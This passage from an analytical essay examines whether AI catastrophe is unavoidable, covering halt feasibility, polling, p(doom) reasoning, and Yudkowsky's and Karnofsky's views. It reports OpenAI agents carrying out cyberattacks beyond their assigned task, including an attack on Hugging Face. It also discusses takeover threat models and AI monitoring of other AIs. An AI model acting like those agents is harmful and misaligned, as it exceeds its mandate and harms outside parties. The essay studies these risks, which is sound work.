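Competition is the usual reason for accepting the second premise. Amodei argued in January that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple, so if one company refuses to build it, others will build it nearly as fast. He also argued that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would convince them to stop, because AI has so much economic and military value and the world has so little means of enforcing an agreement. He added that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest measures because there are trillions of dollars a year to be made.

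The points about companies and countries show that no single company can prevent superintelligence by giving up, and neither can the democracies alone. But for superintelligence to be built "whatever anyone does", it must also be true that the democracies and their rivals could not stop together, and Amodei offered much less support for that claim. He pointed to the lack of an enforcement mechanism, but governments can create one, and MIRI's draft agreement describes in detail how inspectors might enforce a halt.

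His alternative to a halt also makes a halt look more feasible. He wanted democracies to keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from authoritarian countries, which would slow those countries by a few years and give everyone else time to build AI more carefully. If this would work, governments can control the chip supply well enough to hold back a major power for years. An agreed halt would depend on the same control, though it would be harder in one respect, because the United States would have to restrain its own companies as well as its rivals.

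Borretti answers the argument about China more simply, saying that if people in the West can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can people in China, and that neither side has an interest in destroying itself.

An article in Time describes the worry that if a careful laboratory pauses, it may leave the future to a reckless one, as in an arms race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2026) replies that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. People may be racing, but that doesn't show that they have anything to gain from it. If somebody wanted to risk your family's lives to win a very high-stakes chess championship, Grace says, it would matter a great deal whether the championship existed.

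A small example with invented numbers shows what depends on this. Suppose a government values the world as it is at 100, a world in which it alone has a safe superintelligence at 110, and one in which only its rival has one at 50. If both build, it has an even chance of finishing first, which is worth 80 on average. Human extinction is worth nothing. If a superintelligence is 95% likely to kill everyone no matter who builds it, the government's prospects are these:

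| | Rival halts | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Government halts | 100 | 2.5 |
| Government builds | 5.5 | 4 |

If the rival builds, the government does slightly better by building too. But if the rival halts, the government does far better by halting, so a mutual halt would suit both sides and neither would want to break it. Each would still need to trust that the other had halted, which inspections can help with. If the risk is only 5%, the government gets 100 by halting and 104.5 by building when the rival halts, and 47.5 by halting and 76 by building when the rival builds. It would then build in either case, so an agreement would hold only if the members punished cheating.

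The two premises are therefore in tension, because the more certain it is that superintelligence would kill its makers, the less reason anyone has to build it. In an earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that an AI that would ruin its creators is as useless to them as a machine nobody would want, and that no underlying economic force pushes people to make it. They might still build one by mistake. The tension also helps explain why people who reject the first premise so often accept the second, since they think whoever builds superintelligence would benefit from it.

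The example assumes that governments know the risk. If superintelligence is 95% likely to be fatal but governments think the figure is 5%, they will race. Grace allows for this when she considers decision-makers who are firmly committed to being wrong. A defender of the second premise could therefore argue that governments will never believe the warnings. Even if that prediction is correct, it does not show that a halt would fail if governments tried one.

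### What the history of technology shows

Barnett and colleagues rest much of their case on historical examples of independent development. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose civilisations had developed separately for over 10,000 years, both had irrigation, currency and professional armies. AI seems to follow the pattern too. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model two years later.

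These cases are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had telephones. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone, so its history is weak evidence about whether governments could stop a technology if they wanted to.

Barnett and colleagues cite failed prohibitions as evidence. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

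They also explain two apparent exceptions. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job, but nothing replaces nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence that prevention works. They argue that prevention fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

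Setting those exceptions aside leaves few cases to test the rule, and nuclear weapons don't fit it neatly. Borretti points out that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted them. None has them today, even though the weapons are as valuable to their owners as Barnett and colleagues say. But under the first premise, a single builder is enough to kill everyone, so a treaty that kept superintelligence out of most countries would not count as a success, as it would for nuclear weapons.

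Grace has a longer list of valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or for ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, agreed to pause their own work, then adopted rules that banned certain experiments. Countries have barely pursued genetically modifying humans, though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

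She also gives a case in which nobody was holding the technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay counts against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place.

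Most of Grace's examples are of delay, and people may eventually develop everything on her list. She could therefore agree with Barnett and colleagues on nearly all the historical facts and still disagree with them about whether people choose their technologies. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that participants in prominent debates about the future of AI often differ more in their philosophy of technological change than in their knowledge of the technology. That would explain why another historical example rarely settles the argument.

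### Falling costs

Borretti's main evidence against inevitability is that few people can build the most advanced AI. Borretti counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. The few experts they need keep moving between the same employers, and only the United States and China are competing. No government could prevent superintelligence if a clever programmer could build it on a laptop, but an industry this concentrated is much easier to regulate.

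AI development may not stay concentrated among a few developers. At the rate of improvement cited in MIRI's draft agreement, better methods would cut the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $4 million in five years, even if chips became no cheaper. Many more companies and governments could then afford one, and eventually so could criminals. Two governments may be able to stop AI development now but not in 2040.

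The fall in costs is a better argument for the second premise than competition is, because it doesn't depend on anyone refusing to cooperate. But costs fall because researchers keep finding better methods, so a halt that restricted their research would slow the decline. The argument therefore supports the view that time is running out more than the view that it's already too late.

### Finite pressures

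Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk share a bad mental habit, in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". In her description, they treat a regulation as worthless if it won't obstruct every dangerous project, any financial penalty as negligible compared with the profits, and a delay as no delay at all if it can't last forever. She calls this a weak guess and possibly unfair.

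Whether or not Grace is right about people's habits, her point exposes a gap in the argument. The money behind AI is a very large force but a finite one, and so is the power of governments to tax, ban, inspect and imprison. Showing that nobody can prevent superintelligence requires comparing the two, so the trillions of dollars that companies stand to make are not enough to prove that a halt would fail. The money could still be too strong for governments to overcome, and Grace's objection doesn't show that a halt would succeed.

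Barnett and colleagues' image of the stream shows this habit. They accept that barriers can delay the water but treat the delay as unimportant because the water arrives in the end. That may be reasonable for their purposes, since they want automation to come soon. But if superintelligence threatens extinction, the delay could save everyone. A law that halved the speed of progress would turn ten years of preparation into twenty, which might be enough time to make superintelligence safe or to agree on a permanent ban.

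Borretti finds a similar shift in meaning in the word "inevitable", which covers the whole future. Almost anything may happen over a million years, so it is easy to agree that machines will one day surpass us. It doesn't follow that people must build such machines now, just as the certainty of death is no reason to die today. Borretti suggests adding a number of years to the claim. "Superintelligence is inevitable within ten years" is definite enough to argue about, and Borretti thinks it is false.

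Two replies to Barnett and colleagues dispute the assumption that humanity can't steer technology. *Technocalvinism*, by Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago, defends differential technology development, the practice of speeding up some technologies relative to others so that the safer or more useful ones arrive first. Jan Kulveit, writing on LessWrong, accepts that humanity is not well coordinated now but objects that the argument leaves out the possibility that it could become so. Better coordination would help only if it came before somebody built a dangerous system, but defenders of the second premise have to rule out that possibility too, because the premise is that superintelligence will be built "whatever anyone does".

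Grace also complains of a double standard. She writes that for about fifteen years, people around her were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but dismissed slowing AI down as hopelessly ambitious because it would involve coordinating many people. She sees no obvious reason to think that slowing AI down is much harder than the technical problem.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

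In September 2026, eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei asked for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons, that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

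Anthropic's CEO proposed a plan with three steps. Each leading company would admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work during 2026.

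These events count against the crudest form of the second premise, that competition makes any restraint impossible, because two of the companies with the most to lose held back, at least for a while. The events also show that confident judgements about what is politically possible can change quickly.

Voluntary pauses by companies are weak evidence that a worldwide halt would work. A company that pauses can restart when it chooses, and its competitors can keep going in the meantime. A short pause does little harm to a market leader and may protect its reputation. Above all, a voluntary pause doesn't test the hard parts of a halt, such as finding secret computing centres, keeping out new competitors, and holding governments to their promises for decades.

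The companies were not asking for a halt either. The Indian Express reports that Amodei's plan would let companies keep training models, and that he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies. A slowdown on those terms can last only as long as the American lead. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Amodei would also favour pacing, or even a full pause, if governments enforced it. Musk commented that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would do little about the danger MIRI describes, which comes from building a superintelligence, whether or not it is released.

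Governments were less willing than the companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Alberto concludes that the slowdown won't happen. That may well be a good forecast, but two governments' reactions within days of one proposal can't show that they will never agree to anything.

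If no company had paused, that would have been equally weak evidence against a halt. Altman reportedly told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not coordinate. Such a company might refuse to stop alone but welcome a rule that applied to everyone. For this reason Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants governments to set the pace. Karpf agrees that money drives new technologies, but argues that regulation changes what is profitable and concludes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive suggested that everyone slow down.

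In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. He is disputing the first premise. Even someone who thinks that superintelligence is bound to arrive can believe that careful builders would survive it.

### What the public expects

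In the autumn of 2025 the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults about "superhuman AI", which it described as far exceeding the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the results. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 67% expected somebody to develop it, 23% expected government action or the limits of technology to prevent it, and 11% were unsure (the figures are rounded).

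Many of those who expected superhuman AI did not want it. In the same survey, 64% thought that nobody should develop it at all, or not until it had proved safe and controllable, including 30% who said that nobody should ever develop it. Since 67% expected superhuman AI and 64% opposed building it under present conditions, at least 31% of the sample must have held both views.

Bryson Gillette calls this "perceived inevitability", but the respondents had only said what they thought would happen. People can expect something and still think it could be prevented, as voters do when they expect a government to break a promise. The answers about policy suggest that many respondents thought prevention was possible. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until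 it is proven safe. Someone who was sure that no pause could work would have little reason to support one, though a few people may have done so only as a protest.

Among people who scored well on questions about what AI can do, 77% expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of those who scored badly. But among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, only 59% expected it, and 36% expected something to prevent it. The survey's wording may have raised the totals, because respondents first read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

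In a Live Science reader poll, *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI*, Afifi-Sabet asked whether to stop AI before it became powerful enough to wipe people out. Of the 1,787 readers who had responded when Live Science reported the results, 46% wanted to stop development now and 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards existed. 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% thought AI would never become that powerful.

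The headline nevertheless says that readers believe it is too late to stop AI. Live Science based this on the comments below the poll, where it found that most people thought things had already gone too far. The commenters may not have been typical of the voters, since 76% of the voters chose to stop or delay AI. The voters were not typical of the public either, because they were readers of a science site who chose to take part.

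Later polling confirms that Americans want more regulation of AI, but it does not show that they think regulation could prevent superintelligence. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) survey found that 68% of 1,320 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of them may have been thinking of jobs or privacy.

None of these polls included a question about whether doom is locked in. To measure how many people believe it is, a pollster would also have to ask whether governments could still prevent superintelligence if they all tried, and whether humanity could survive it if they failed. Only people who answered no to both questions would accept both premises.

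## What a high probability of doom commits a person to

Anyone who rejects one of those premises thinks humanity may still avoid doom. A higher p(doom) does not by itself commit them to supporting more drastic measures, because it only measures how bad the situation is. To choose a policy, they also need a view about what would improve the situation.

### The difference an action makes

The benefit of an action depends on how far it lowers the probability of doom:

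benefit = (P(D if nobody acts) − P(D if somebody acts)) × value of avoiding doom

The action is worth taking if this benefit exceeds the cost, which includes whatever else the same time and money could have achieved.

Suppose Greta puts p(doom) at 90%. She thinks there is no chance of a halt to AI development without a large campaign, and a one in a thousand chance with one. Even if a halt removed all the risk, the campaign would lower her p(doom) only to 89.91%. Hugo thinks there is a 25% chance of doom unless governments impose a halt, and a 20% chance that they will. His p(doom) is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. He believes the same campaign would double the chance of a halt to 40%, which would lower his p(doom) to 15%. Hugo therefore expects the campaign to reduce p(doom) by more than 50 times as much as Greta does, though she is far more worried.

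Greta may still have good reason to do something else. If she thinks a research programme would lower her p(doom) from 90% to 88%, the programme is worth over 20 times as much to her as the campaign. Someone else with a p(doom) of 90% might think the research is hopeless and a halt is achievable, and would therefore campaign.

The size of p(doom) does limit how much an action can achieve. Hugo's risk can fall by at most 20 percentage points, while Greta's can fall by 90. If both believed that a system of inspections would halve the risk, they would expect it to lower his by 10 points and hers by 45. A high p(doom) is therefore a good reason to search for a measure that works, and to make large sacrifices for it if one is found.

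A much lower probability of doom can also be enough reason to refuse a risk when people have a safe alternative. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares imagines an aeroplane with no landing gear. The engineers want everyone to board because they plan to build the gear during the flight and think they have an 80% chance of succeeding. Nobody would get on, since the risk of failure is 20%, the same as Hugo's figure, and passengers can avoid it by staying on the ground. Greta would say that the plane has already taken off with everyone aboard, so the passengers should help build the landing gear. Bostrom might add that some passengers are dying and need to reach a hospital.

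### Odds, bits and the success curve

Yudkowsky's position in his 2022 post about dying with dignity was close to Greta's. He expected people to find it hard to keep working for such a small chance of survival. He wanted them to change their goal to "dignity", his name for gains in the log odds of survival, rather than persuade themselves that the odds were better.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, and a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. Log odds are the logarithm of this ratio. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

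log odds in bits = log₂(p / (1 − p))

One more bit doubles the odds. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point.

| Chance of survival | Log odds (bits) | Chance after one more bit | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

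Going from 1% to 50% takes about 6.6 bits, because the odds must grow 99-fold.

When the chance of survival is plotted against log odds, these values form an S-shaped line that Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve. The curve is nearly flat close to 0%, steepest at 50%, and nearly flat again close to 100%. Its slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival, so a very small gain in log odds raises that chance about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%.

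Someone who gives humanity an even chance of survival may have more reason to make sacrifices than someone who gives it one in a thousand. This is why Yudkowsky fought hardest when the odds seemed about even.

The scale has no finite value at zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Anyone who measures progress in bits therefore assumes that doom is not certain to be locked in. Emil, who thought doom 90% likely to be locked in, could still use the scale, but no plan could take him above −3.2 bits.

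### Is every bit worth the same?

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for as many units of dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%, even though the second increase is more than 160 times as large in percentage points.

A commenter under the post showed that using the measure can also lead someone to choose the wrong plan. Suppose one plan is equally likely to give humanity a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, an average of 0.55%, and another gives a definite 0.5%. Anyone who simply wants humanity to survive should choose the first. But a person who maximised log odds would choose the second, because its log odds are −7.6 bits, while the first plan's average is −8.3.

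The commenter added that such a person might avoid learning relevant facts. Before anyone knows how the first plan will turn out, the chance of survival is 0.55%, or −7.5 bits. Afterward it will be either −10.0 or −6.6 bits, an average of −8.3. Someone who took the measure literally would therefore prefer not to find out. This is a problem for Yudkowsky, because he recommends dignity as a way of facing the truth.

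A reply in the same discussion defends bits as a short-term guide and compares them to a gambler's strategy. A gambler who expects more chances to bet should refuse to stake all their money on a 51% chance of doubling it, and should instead risk a fraction each time so that the winnings build up. Similarly, humanity ultimately needs a high probability of survival, but while that probability is low, it should collect improvements that add up. Ten projects worth one bit each would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 51%. The first would add 0.1 percentage points and the tenth nearly 17, but the tenth would achieve very little without the other nine.

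This is a good answer if the other projects will happen. Yudkowsky expected only a handful of them, and three would raise the probability of survival from 0.1% to 0.8%. That probability is the better measure for choosing between complete plans.

Yudkowsky defends the goal of "dying with dignity" mainly on psychological grounds. People who need a real prospect of survival to feel motivated may exaggerate a plan's chances. If they value even a one-bit improvement in humanity's log odds of survival for its own sake, they can keep working without deceiving themselves. For him, dying with dignity includes continuing to live mentally in the world you think is real, however sad it is.

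### The case against convenient assumptions

In the post, an imaginary reader with a clever scheme for saving the world asks whether to act as though it will work, since everyone is dead anyway if it can't.

This argument is partly right. If a plan makes a difference only when some assumption is true, the planner can often ignore the cases where the assumption is false. The success curve seems to strengthen the argument. Someone unsure whether the chance of survival is 0.1% or 50% should usually think harder about the 50% case, because one bit adds much more to the chance of survival there.

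Yudkowsky replies that people who reason like this stop treating the assumption as unlikely and act as if it were true. They then overlook the harm the plan does if it is false. Suppose humanity has a 3% chance of survival through ordinary research, and somebody proposes moving half the researchers to a scheme that depends on an assumption with a 1% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, the chance of survival rises to 90%. If it is false, the lost research lowers the chance to 1.5%. The overall chance with the scheme is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.015, or about 2.4%, so the scheme makes things worse. Anyone who took the assumption as true would compare 90% with 3% and go ahead.

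Yudkowsky also thinks people rarely stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome fact, they tell themselves that they may as well assume it is false, because otherwise they are doomed. If three independent assumptions each have a one-in-ten chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a thousand. He says that if there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

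On his account, survivors would have kept an accurate picture of the situation so that they could take advantage of one of the surprises he called miracles. Some such surprise is more likely than the specific one that someone's plan depends on.

His argument about how plans fail is weaker. He claims that a plan in an untested field that seems 40% likely to work really has a 0% chance, and that even a plan he found fully convincing might work half the time. Plans do tend to go worse than planners expect, but he offers no data to support lowering the odds this much. Anyone who does so for every proposal will conclude that survival is nearly impossible, almost regardless of what the proposals are.

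### Ladish's reply

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise the log odds of survival, but he objects to the attitude of "dying with dignity". He says the phrase makes most people think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, which he finds demotivating.

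He takes his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a player who is losing. A player who is far behind will almost always lose if she just tries to limit the damage. She does better to work out which draws would let her win and play so that she is ready for one of them. If only one of the 40 cards left in her deck can help, she should play as though she will draw it next. She knows the chance is only 2.5%, but she will lose if she plays any other way.

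This resembles the reasoning that Yudkowsky rejects, and Ladish recognises the risk. A card player knows what is in the deck and loses nothing by betting on the one good card, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive, and a bad bet on one of them may ruin the others. Ladish therefore warns against waiting for one clever scheme to work. Playing to one's outs may mean spending most of the time looking for outs, such as alignment methods that could work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would slow the race.

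He does allow one kind of bet on unlikely events. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. For instance, if survival requires both a treaty and a technical breakthrough, a researcher can work on the breakthrough while thinking the treaty unlikely. The researcher then assumes there will be a treaty because no plan can succeed without one, rather than because the assumption suits their own plan.

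Ladish thinks he and Yudkowsky recommend the same strategy, and he seems to be right, since both want people to keep trying, be honest with themselves about the odds, and be ready for a lucky break. They differ about hope. Yudkowsky advises readers not to set their hearts on survival, while Ladish says looking forward to a good future helps him get up in the morning.

The comments under Yudkowsky's post suggest that his framing motivates some people and not others. One reader wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, while another said they were going drinking. Bensinger recommended that people try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

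### Karnofsky's "success without dignity"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, rejected Yudkowsky's estimate itself. In 2023 he argued that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and produced no surprising insights. He called such an outcome "success without dignity".

In his story, companies first build AI systems about as capable as people. These may be easy to align, or simple precautions may be enough, such as training some AIs to look for dangers in others. Safe systems then greatly outnumber dangerous ones and do much of the alignment research and monitoring. They might find a solution that takes few resources and works for more advanced AI too, or produce evidence of danger so clear that governments impose strict standards.

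Karnofsky considers three objections. AI might advance far past human level before the safe systems could help. It might be very hard to build human-level systems that don't acquire ambitious goals of their own. Or a few dangerous systems might cause a catastrophe even if safe ones far outnumbered them. He thinks each objection is less than 50% likely to be correct. But if each had a 40% chance of being correct and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only 0.6³, or about 22%. That is still enough to support his claim of more than 10%.

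Karnofsky says he is not telling anyone to relax. If humanity is on the steep part of the curve, extra effort is worth more than Yudkowsky thinks, and more kinds of work are useful. Somebody who believes only a miracle can save humanity will care mainly about buying time and supporting brilliant researchers. Karnofsky also sees value in better security, clear communication and good relations with regulators. He suspects that belief in a miracle appeals to people who dislike that sort of work, which would make it a convenient assumption too.

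Events since 2023 have both weakened and strengthened Karnofsky's case. He thought it a good sign that companies in 2023 trained their leading models with very little reinforcement learning, but guessed that this would change for the worse. They now use a great deal of it. On the other hand, his case depends partly on people noticing warnings. After about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Soares told an interviewer that the incident gave him hope, because it had shown part of his own argument in public without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Governments have not yet responded with the strict monitoring that Karnofsky describes.

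Other researchers expect even more time to react. According to IBTimes UK, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that an AI would need four distinct capabilities to threaten extinction, and that the threat would develop over a long period. If so, a government loses less by waiting for better evidence than it would if Yudkowsky were right.

### Do tiny chances justify unlimited effort?

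About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average. If future generations count as well, the number could be far larger. A person might conclude that they should give up their money, health and friendships for even the smallest reduction in that risk.

This problem arises for someone who thinks doom is almost locked in, or whose own contribution is tiny. Greta's 90% does not lead to it by itself, because a one-in-ten chance of survival isn't tiny.

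One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined someone who devotes their life to building a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. As success looks less and less likely, they can't bring themselves to stop because so much is at stake, though they might have produced something useful in those years. Even when a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth something, a person still has to compare it with what else they could do, including other ways of lowering the same risk.

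It also matters whether the tiny chance of making a difference is real, because a calculation that leaves this out will justify almost any action. Aircraft engineers have good reason to remove a one-in-a-million fault, because records and tests show that the fault exists and that the repair works. Nobody can measure the effect of one more campaigner on AI doom to within one in a million, and a clumsy campaigner could do harm.

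Yudkowsky thinks people can't fight at full strength all the time and should save their greatest efforts for when effort will make the most difference.

### Breaking ordinary moral rules

In the post, Yudkowsky rejects lying or stealing even to prevent everyone's death, mostly on practical grounds. His imaginary reader asks about robbing a bank for a good cause, and about lying to people about how much hope there is, to raise money or keep them calm. He answers that people who reason well about consequences also consider the effect on trust and what would happen if everyone did the same. If good people lied whenever the stakes were high, nobody could rely on their word, and they would find it much harder to cooperate when a real opportunity came.

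He also argues that no extreme and unethical act would save the world, and writes, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." On this view, a very high p(doom) counts against breaking the rules, because it is pointless to do something terrible and then die anyway.

That argument would not restrain somebody who believed that a crime would succeed. A person with Hugo's 20% might think a single act of sabotage could remove most of the risk. A better reason not to commit one, which applies at any p(doom), is that people who are frightened and convinced that they alone can save the world are bad judges of whether a crime would help. If they are wrong, they have done serious harm for nothing. Ladish likewise says that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that playing to one's outs does not justify carrying out a bad one.

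Soares said in the interview that he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if the people running them were trying to build superintelligence and had a real chance of succeeding. He compared this to American strikes on Iran's uranium enrichment sites. His claim is about what states may do, and it doesn't justify the use of force by individuals who fear AI. Someone could share his p(doom) and still oppose the strikes, for example because they might start a war.

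### Saving for retirement

For about ten years, Soares has not paid into his 401(k), an American retirement account that usually carries a penalty for early withdrawals. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes the decision to certainty, but Soares's estimate of "more than 50%" within a decade is well short of that. He also says he does everything he can to prevent extinction.

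Deciding how much to save differs from choosing a policy because one person's savings have no effect on whether humanity survives. The decision depends only on how likely that person is to be alive to spend the money. Somebody with a 60% p(doom) has the same reason to save less whether they think doom is locked in or think governments could prevent it but are foolishly letting it happen.

Even so, a p(doom) above 50% doesn't make saving pointless. At 4% a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $3,200 in 30 years. If the saver has an even chance of living to spend it, the average return is about $1,600. That average falls below the original $1,000 only when the chance of survival is under about 31%. Soares's figure covers ten years, so his chance of reaching old age may be well below 31%.

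Whether it makes sense to save for retirement also depends on how humanity survives. Soares will probably need money in old age if governments halt AI, as he hopes, but savings may hardly matter if somebody builds a safe superintelligence. Elon Musk reaches much the same conclusion about saving as Soares, from a nearly opposite forecast. He expects AI and robots to make goods so plentiful that retirement savings become "irrelevant", according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*.

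Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes people who had other reasons for not saving. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was not putting money into his 401(k) because he wanted access to it in a war or another disaster. The economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon weren't saving for their children's college education, because they expected AI to become smarter than most people, and they spent some of their money on an expensive holiday. A decision to stop saving is therefore poor evidence that someone has a high p(doom), and even weaker evidence that they think doom is locked in.

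A seriously ill patient can sensibly make a will and also take the treatment. Soares recalled a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis wrote that if the atomic bomb came, it should find people doing ordinary things like playing tennis, not cowering. Soares's own version was "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties."

Joshua Clymer, who had left his degree at Columbia University to work at the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace that he felt as though a doctor had given him a diagnosis. He wanted to be able to go home and hug his parents, and he thought fatalism did nobody any good, whether or not the apocalypse was near.

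## What the belief that nothing can help commits a person to

Clymer left university to save humanity. Someone who is sure that doom is locked in has as good a reason as Clymer to go home and hug their parents, but no reason to leave university for that purpose.

### What certainty implies

Someone who is sure that doom is locked in sets q, the probability that it is already too late, at or near 1. Since p(doom) can't be lower than q, their p(doom) must also be at or near 1. They have no reason to campaign for a halt, work on alignment or pursue any other plan as a means of survival, because they think doom will follow regardless.

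If nothing humanity can do would avert doom, people may also have no duty to avert it. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a precise version, on which a person has a duty at a given time only if they have both the ability and the opportunity to carry it out at that time.

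A low chance of success doesn't excuse someone from a duty on the grounds that they can't fulfill it. Vranas counts a chess player as able to beat an opponent who usually beats her. He also counts a woman as able to retrieve her wallet from a cesspool even if she can't bring herself to put her arm in. By the same standard, a government that can't bring itself to sign a treaty is still able to sign it. But Vranas thinks that someone who doesn't know how to play chess can't play it. If nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, nobody has a duty to do so today, but companies do know how to refrain from building one.

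The duties Vranas has in mind depend on the facts of a person's situation, not on what that person has reason to believe. So someone who wrongly thinks that doom is locked in may still have a duty to help prevent it, even though their belief commits them to denying that duty.

Critics object that the principle that "ought" implies "can" lets people escape their duties by making themselves unable to carry them out. Vranas imagines a student who promised a paper by 9 am, went to the cinema the night before, and at 8:57 has nothing to hand in. The professor says the duty still stands. Vranas thinks it ended when the student could no longer meet it, and that new duties usually replace one that lapses this way. A man who is on a plane at the hour of his wedding can't keep his promise to marry, but he owes the woman an apology. Company leaders who let humanity's last chance to prevent doom pass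 would no longer have a duty to prevent it, but they would still be to blame and might owe everyone else the truth about what they had done.

According to PhilPapers' *Ought Implies Can*, philosophers have criticised the principle since the 1960s, and they disagree about whether Kant held it. In Michael Stocker's 1971 example, a man ought to clear broken glass from a path that children use barefoot, but some of the children tie him to a tree. He can fairly object that they are keeping him from his duty, which suggests that he still has the duty even though he can't carry it out. The dispute affects whom we should blame more than what anyone should do next, and even Vranas's professor admits that there is no advice left to give the student.

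### Reasons that don't depend on survival

A person can believe that doom is locked in but that it can still be delayed. With 8 billion people alive, each year of delay would add about 8 billion years of life. They could therefore still campaign for a halt to AI development, just as a patient with an incurable cancer may accept a treatment that gives them another year. But they might prefer a weak agreement that starts now and collapses after five years to a strong one that takes ten years to negotiate, because they think delay is all anyone can achieve.

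Doom also covers outcomes other than extinction. Someone who is sure that humanity will permanently lose control of its future can still try to make life under those conditions less bad.

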